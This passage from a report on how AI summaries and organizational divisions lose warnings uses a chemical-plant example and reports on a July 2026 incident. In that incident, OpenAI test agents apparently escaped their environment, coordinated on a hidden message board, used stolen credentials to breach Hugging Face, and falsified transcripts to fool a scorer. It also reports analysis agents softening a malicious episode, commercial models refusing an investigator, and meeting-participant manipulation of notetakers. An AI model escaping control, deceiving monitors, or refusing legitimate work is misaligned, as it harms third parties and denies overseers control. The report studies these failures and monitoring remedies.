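Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, start from the source instead. They replace one fact in it with alternatives of the same type and use a language model to measure how much less likely the existing summary becomes. At the plant, the software could change "since they changed the seal" to "since they changed the filter". If the summary mentions the seal, its likelihood should drop sharply. If its likelihood hardly changes, the summary probably left the seal out. But someone first has to choose which fact to test, so the method suits known dangers better than weak signals.

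### Phrasing remarks for the notetaker

People who know that a model will summarize what they say may start to choose their words with the summary in mind. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, predict that this will happen in meetings where AI takes the notes. Colleagues treat the notes as an impartial record, so a participant who wants to influence a decision has a reason to address the notetaker as well as the people in the room. They call this "AI summarization optimization" and compare it to the way website owners write for search engines.

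They expect people to use phrases such as "key takeaway" and "action item", which match the headings in many notetakers' summaries. People might also keep their statements short, repeat them, and speak early or when the meeting changes topic. One of their examples is "What matters here is the efficiency gains, not the temporary cost overrun." That sentence could keep a warning about the overrun out of the record, even though no one hid the overrun from the people in the room.

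The evidence supports only part of this argument. Evron and Schneier cite research in which models gave too much weight to the beginning or end of a text and responded to particular phrasing. Alessa and colleagues found that about 10 percent of summaries favored the beginning of the text over the middle, and the European Parliament debates showed how much a speaker's position can matter. But Evron and Schneier report no test of whether meeting participants speak this way, or whether doing so works on the notetakers companies use.

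If they are right, a hesitant colleague with a real doubt would be at a disadvantage. Suppose an engineer says halfway through a meeting, "It might be the sensor, but that's three times now." The head of maintenance ends the discussion with "Key takeaway: Pump 2 is back within limits." His remark is short, confident and already phrased as a summary. The engineer used the kind of conversational hedge that became much rarer in the summaries of medical videos. He may not intend to manipulate anyone, since managers closed discussions this way long before AI notetakers.

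She could learn the same technique and say, "Action item: find out why Pump 2 has run warm since the seal change." That would probably improve her chances, and it states her doubt without exaggerating it. But she has to know about the technique and feel entitled to assign work to her superiors. The people least likely to use the technique may be those whose silence Vaughan traced to rank and position.

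Some defenses that Evron and Schneier suggest could make things worse for her. A notetaker that gives more weight to senior speakers would favor the head of maintenance. One that favors "consensus over fervor" would tend to drop a lone objection. One that discounts repetition could discount a fault that people keep mentioning because it keeps coming back. Other defenses, such as checking the notes after the meeting, don't have this problem.

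### Speaking less freely on the record

An AI notetaker could also discourage people from raising a doubt at all. In *I, Robot?* (2025), one author kept a diary for seven months while logging their speech to personalize an AI communication aid. Within two weeks, they noticed that they were avoiding words, phrases and tones they would normally have used. This is very limited evidence about notetakers, because it is one person's experience and logging everyday speech is more intrusive than recording a weekly meeting.

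*AutoMeet* (2025) reports a survey in automotive engineering that asked whether people would let a system record their meetings to write the minutes. On a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no), the 41 answers averaged 1.59, closer to yes than to no. Twelve people gave confidential or personal data as a reason against recording, four said they felt uncomfortable, and four worried about misuse. People who agree to be recorded may still speak less freely, and neither of these works measured what anyone left unsaid in a meeting.

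The survey question also promised that the system would delete the recording after processing. That promise may help people speak freely, but deleting the recording removes the only full source that someone could use to check the minutes for omissions. If the company keeps the recording, the engineer can later prove that she raised the problem, but she may be less willing to say "I don't like it" during the meeting.

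### From shoppers to directors

The exact rates in these experiments probably don't apply to a boardroom. Directors answer for their decisions, so they have more reason to check than someone shopping for a headlamp, and they can question the people who wrote the reports. But they also have longer documents to read and may not understand them. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, summaries that stressed benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the topic. They may influence a director who has never seen the pump in much the same way.

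A board also has several readers. If each of ten directors independently opened the log behind 1 percent of the items in a report, there would be about a 10 percent chance that at least one of them opened the log for any given item. If each opened 10 percent, the chance would be about 65 percent. In practice, the directors may all check the same alarming items, or each may assume that someone else has checked.

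Difficulty noticing what a summary leaves out is more likely to carry over, because it depends on the summary as well as the reader. A director with years of engineering experience might think to ask what had changed before the bearing ran warm, but the links still wouldn't help.

None of these experiments compared managers, clinicians or analysts who made a decision from an AI summary with colleagues who had the full documents and the same deadline. So they don't show whether a summary that omitted the seal could still help a director who has ten minutes for six departments.

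## What deployed systems and incidents show

Most evidence from the field comes from asking people what they have noticed or from investigating after something has gone wrong. This is because company directors may not know that a model wrote part of a report, and nobody can give them a list of the warnings it should contain. Researchers running an experiment, by contrast, have both the source and the summary and know which model wrote the summary.

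### AI tools that managers can't see

Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 senior people at 27 Australian organizations that provide communications, energy, or water and sewerage services. They asked about "shadow AI", or AI tools that staff use without the organization's approval. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes, and all took place between December 2025 and April 2026.

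Participants from 26 of the 27 organizations described shadow AI as common. The other organization had blocked unapproved tools early and reported none. Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft, edit and summarize documents, including reports and regulatory text, and one participant admitted using a chatbot to prepare a technical report. Nobody reported unapproved AI agents.

At the chemical plant, the supervisor might paste his team's thirty log entries into a chatbot on his own phone and copy its summary into the weekly report. The head of maintenance would assume the supervisor had weighed each entry himself. Nobody would check the summary for omissions by the chatbot, because nobody else would know he had used one.

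Approved software can cause a similar problem. Participants described vendors turning on AI features with little notice, and one complained that vendors "change the model whenever they want". A company could therefore be using a different summarizer from the one it checked without knowing it. In the financial tests, replacing one summarizing model with another often changed the reader's decision.

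Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues conclude that organizations lose track of what information AI tools process and how the results influence decisions. After an accident, an organization may be unable to reconstruct how someone produced a document or who was responsible for it. Banning the tools could make this worse, because staff might switch to personal devices, where, one study participant said, "we can't see it at all". Many organizations preferred to monitor use, and one organization's software for detecting leaks of sensitive data recorded more than 1,300 events in a month. But such software mostly shows that people are using AI and gives much less information about what they use it for.

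Participants often cited the lack of serious harm as a reason to tolerate shadow AI. The researchers call this "risk normalization", and it resembles the way NASA came to accept damage that its shuttles had survived.

These interviews are good evidence that managers lose sight of AI use, but only indirect evidence that warnings get lost. The breaches participants described mainly involved staff uploading sensitive information to public tools. The researchers inferred some of the other risks from gaps in the organizations' controls. They also interviewed leaders, who rely on others to learn what frontline staff do. One participant put shadow AI use at "close to 80 or 90% of people", but this can only be a guess because the participant can't see most of that use. Staff who use chatbots to write the reports could say more about what the chatbots leave out.

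### The signs before the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, left a much fuller record. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Some of the agents got out, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI didn't realize until July 20 that its own agents were responsible.

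In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several earlier signs.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Who noticed at the time | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents in training began leaving one another notes in a shared software store, and one used an exposed Hugging Face credential | Apparently nobody | The notes grew into an improvised message board |
| Around May 26 | An agent used the message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI describes no response |
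| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about activity on the research network | Incident responders and on-call staff | Responders traced the activity to the security test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| July 4–6 | The software store failed after heavy use by agents | Incident responders, who found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Staff took it offline, fixed the flaw and rebuilt it, and security tests resumed on July 7 |

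The internal team's observation came more than six weeks before the attack, and the June 27 alert came two weeks before it. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

In the record, the events between June 27 and July 6 most resemble structural secrecy. The responders who investigated the June alert knew that agents were using a message board. Yet OpenAI states that on July 5 and 6 the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The information may never have reached these leaders, or they may have known about the board without seeing why it was important. OpenAI's wording allows for both, and it doesn't explain how the June finding was lost.

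The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. OpenAI says that one team had seen instances of forbidden internet access. This raises the question of whether a company knows something when only one of its teams does, which is much the same question Vaughan asked about NASA.

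OpenAI doesn't say why the on-call staff let the test continue in June. They may have done so because a test of hacking skills is supposed to produce hostile-looking activity. An alert that would alarm a bank's security team could have looked routine here, especially once responders had traced it to a known test.

The July outage was closer to a mixed signal, because a repair quickly followed the bad news. Staff fixed the flaw that agents had used to take control of the software store, but the agents still tended to look for other agents and work with them. By July 8, new agents had set up another message board in the rebuilt store. NASA made a similar error when it treated foam damage as a tile repair problem. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing it can take expertise from several teams.

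The earliest and weakest sign appeared in May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as May 13. He and other researchers thought this looked like an attempt to find a way in, though they had no evidence that it succeeded. He believes that catching it could have prevented the July attack. He may be right, but in May it would have been a few strange requests in one training run, and nobody yet knew what to look for.

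Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an attacker had broken in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI's responders to the security test again, but at first they saw no connection with Hugging Face. They made the connection on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and compared findings with Hugging Face's staff.

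### Warnings that reached executives

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times report, describes other warnings that did reach top executives, in emails two employees sent months before the attack. The employees worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. A spokesperson told the newspaper that the company took all such concerns seriously.

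Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian article based on Reuters reporting, adds that staff's security concerns had reached both executives and the board. Those concerns were about issues such as overly broad access to internal documents, so they don't show that the board knew about the agents.

If the Times describes the emails accurately, structural secrecy can't explain the whole failure, because the executives received a plain warning and chose speed, much as managers overrode the engineers' objections the night before Challenger's launch. California's attorney general makes a similar accusation in a lawsuit against OpenAI. In a statement reported in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, he argues that the attack was foreseeable because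 OpenAI chose to run models it knew were dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough oversight. No court has yet tested that claim.

But an executive who had read the emails would still not have known about the message board. The emails warned that monitoring was too weak, whereas the June alert was evidence of what the agents were doing. The decision to press ahead probably meant staff noticed fewer signs, and the division between teams kept some of the signs they did notice from the people who could have put them together.

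### Whether an AI layer filtered the signs

The documents point to divided teams, weak escalation and poor judgment rather than to AI filtering of information. In OpenAI's account, an internal team saw the forbidden internet access, responders investigated the June alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The security tool that raised the alert worked. OpenAI mentions no AI system that summarized these findings or decided which of them leaders would see.

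Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. Using AI to monitor the test might have helped. OpenAI already had models that monitored other models' written reasoning, but it had used them mainly on internal coding work and not on research tests like this one.

OpenAI's planned remedies fit this explanation. They include rules for when staff must escalate a warning, a list of the teams that must take part in the response, and clear authority to pause a test. Unauthorized coordination between agents is now one of the listed reasons to escalate. These remedies would make little sense if every warning had reached the right people, though they don't prove what caused the failure.

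The agents also tried to hide what they were doing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research, estimates that agents falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Either way, the concealment was deliberate and aimed mostly at an automated scorer that the agents expected to check their work. It doesn't explain the missed warnings, because the June responders found the message board anyway.

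This conclusion depends heavily on OpenAI's own account. METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's response to the early signs, and METR didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI also had legal reasons to choose its words carefully. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company earlier in the week the report came out. Staff may also have used AI to write up or read the June findings without anyone thinking it worth recording. The Australian interviews suggest that such unrecorded use is common elsewhere.

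### How AI agents softened the investigation

During METR's investigation after the attack, an AI layer did make a sign of danger less noticeable. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If each transcript had been only a million tokens long, or about 750,000 words, the three researchers would have needed roughly eleven years of full-time work to read them all.

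The researchers gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed large groups of other agents and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked what they could, but the reports were often hard to understand and didn't always highlight the most important findings.

In one of the transcripts, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a false and innocent-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, noting that the agent that submitted the change had obtained approval from the message board. That approval came from other agents taking part in the attack.

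METR thinks the analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. A model summarizing the notes of a team that treats warm bearings as normal might likewise play down worrying temperatures recorded in those notes. In the METR case, the analysis model was also one of the two models involved in the attack, so it was in effect reviewing its own copies' work. The researchers found no specific evidence that it had softened the account on purpose, but they couldn't rule out deception elsewhere in its analysis.

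One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also worried that the agents might have made the attackers look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

This is the closest field evidence of an AI layer hiding how serious something is. It includes the original transcript, the softened account, and readers who depended on that account. We know about it because the researchers were skeptical, went back to the evidence, and published their tool's mistakes. A manager reading a weekly summary would be less likely to do any of these.

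METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But the investigators had six days, and they say an investigation like this would have been "completely infeasible" in that time without AI. Without the analysis agents, most of the transcripts and the warnings in them would have gone unread.

### What AI systems have helped people find

Some of the best examples of AI revealing danger come from the same incident. OpenAI reviewed the recorded reasoning from millions of past runs, more than people could have read unaided. It found that agents had increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the attack. A single attempt might have looked like an oddity, and the increase became visible only when OpenAI looked across many runs, which nobody had been doing before July.

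Hugging Face used AI to investigate the attack. According to SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, a Czech report, the company first tried commercial models, which refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an openly available model, on its own computers to go through a log of more than 17,000 events. A refusal can delay an investigation, but the user knows about it. If a model had skipped the most suspicious events without notice, the investigators might have assumed that the log was clean.

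In both cases, people already knew something was wrong. A harder test is whether AI can raise a warning before anyone suspects a problem. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes OpenAI's new system for doing this. One layer looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then examine the first model's reasoning and tool use, and AI agents can read the full transcript to decide whether a person needs to step in.

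OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity through this system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the test environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI knew what had happened when it improved its monitoring, so the replay mainly tests the system on a familiar kind of warning.

Stronger evidence comes from a real case in September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. In May, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission, but OpenAI describes no response to that.

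We can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from AI. By September, OpenAI had been through a public crisis, and its staff had strong reason to take an alert seriously. The account of the September case also comes from OpenAI, and one success is little evidence of the miss rate.

Even a perfect monitor would have helped in June only if people had acted on its alerts. Under OpenAI's new procedure, responders are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The people who want to continue therefore have to show that the alert is false, whereas Challenger's engineers had to show that flying was unsafe.

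The rule will be hardest to follow if the monitors produce many false alarms. Each pause interrupts expensive work, so staff who have just dealt with twenty harmless alerts may be tempted to call the next one harmless too. OpenAI also has to make sure that its monitoring layers don't drop a warning before it reaches staff.

### Warnings that leave no record

Investigators usually start from the damage and work backwards. After the attack on Hugging Face, they could pick out the June 27 alert and ask why the test had continued. If the agents had stopped at the message board, the decision to continue might have looked sensible, and nobody outside OpenAI would have had much reason to ask about it. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts its staff dismissed without harm. Without that number, we can't tell whether the staff were careless or made a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

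Even recognized incidents may stay private. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report that cites NBC News, California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times but had made only 27 cases public. If that is true, anyone who relied on public reports would have seen at most a third of the cases OpenAI knew about.

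The public is more likely to hear about monitoring successes than failures. OpenAI had good reason to announce that its monitors caught the September escape within 15 minutes, but it has less reason to announce any escape they missed, and it may not know of one. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders made them public, so a count of incidents can't rely only on OpenAI's own monitoring.

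A summary that drops a warning usually leaves even less evidence. Suppose the bearing on Pump 2 seemed warm only because of a faulty sensor, which a contractor replaces during routine maintenance. Because there is no accident, no investigator will ever look for the engineer's remark about the seal, which never reached the directors. The reports would have dropped that remark even if the seal had been failing.
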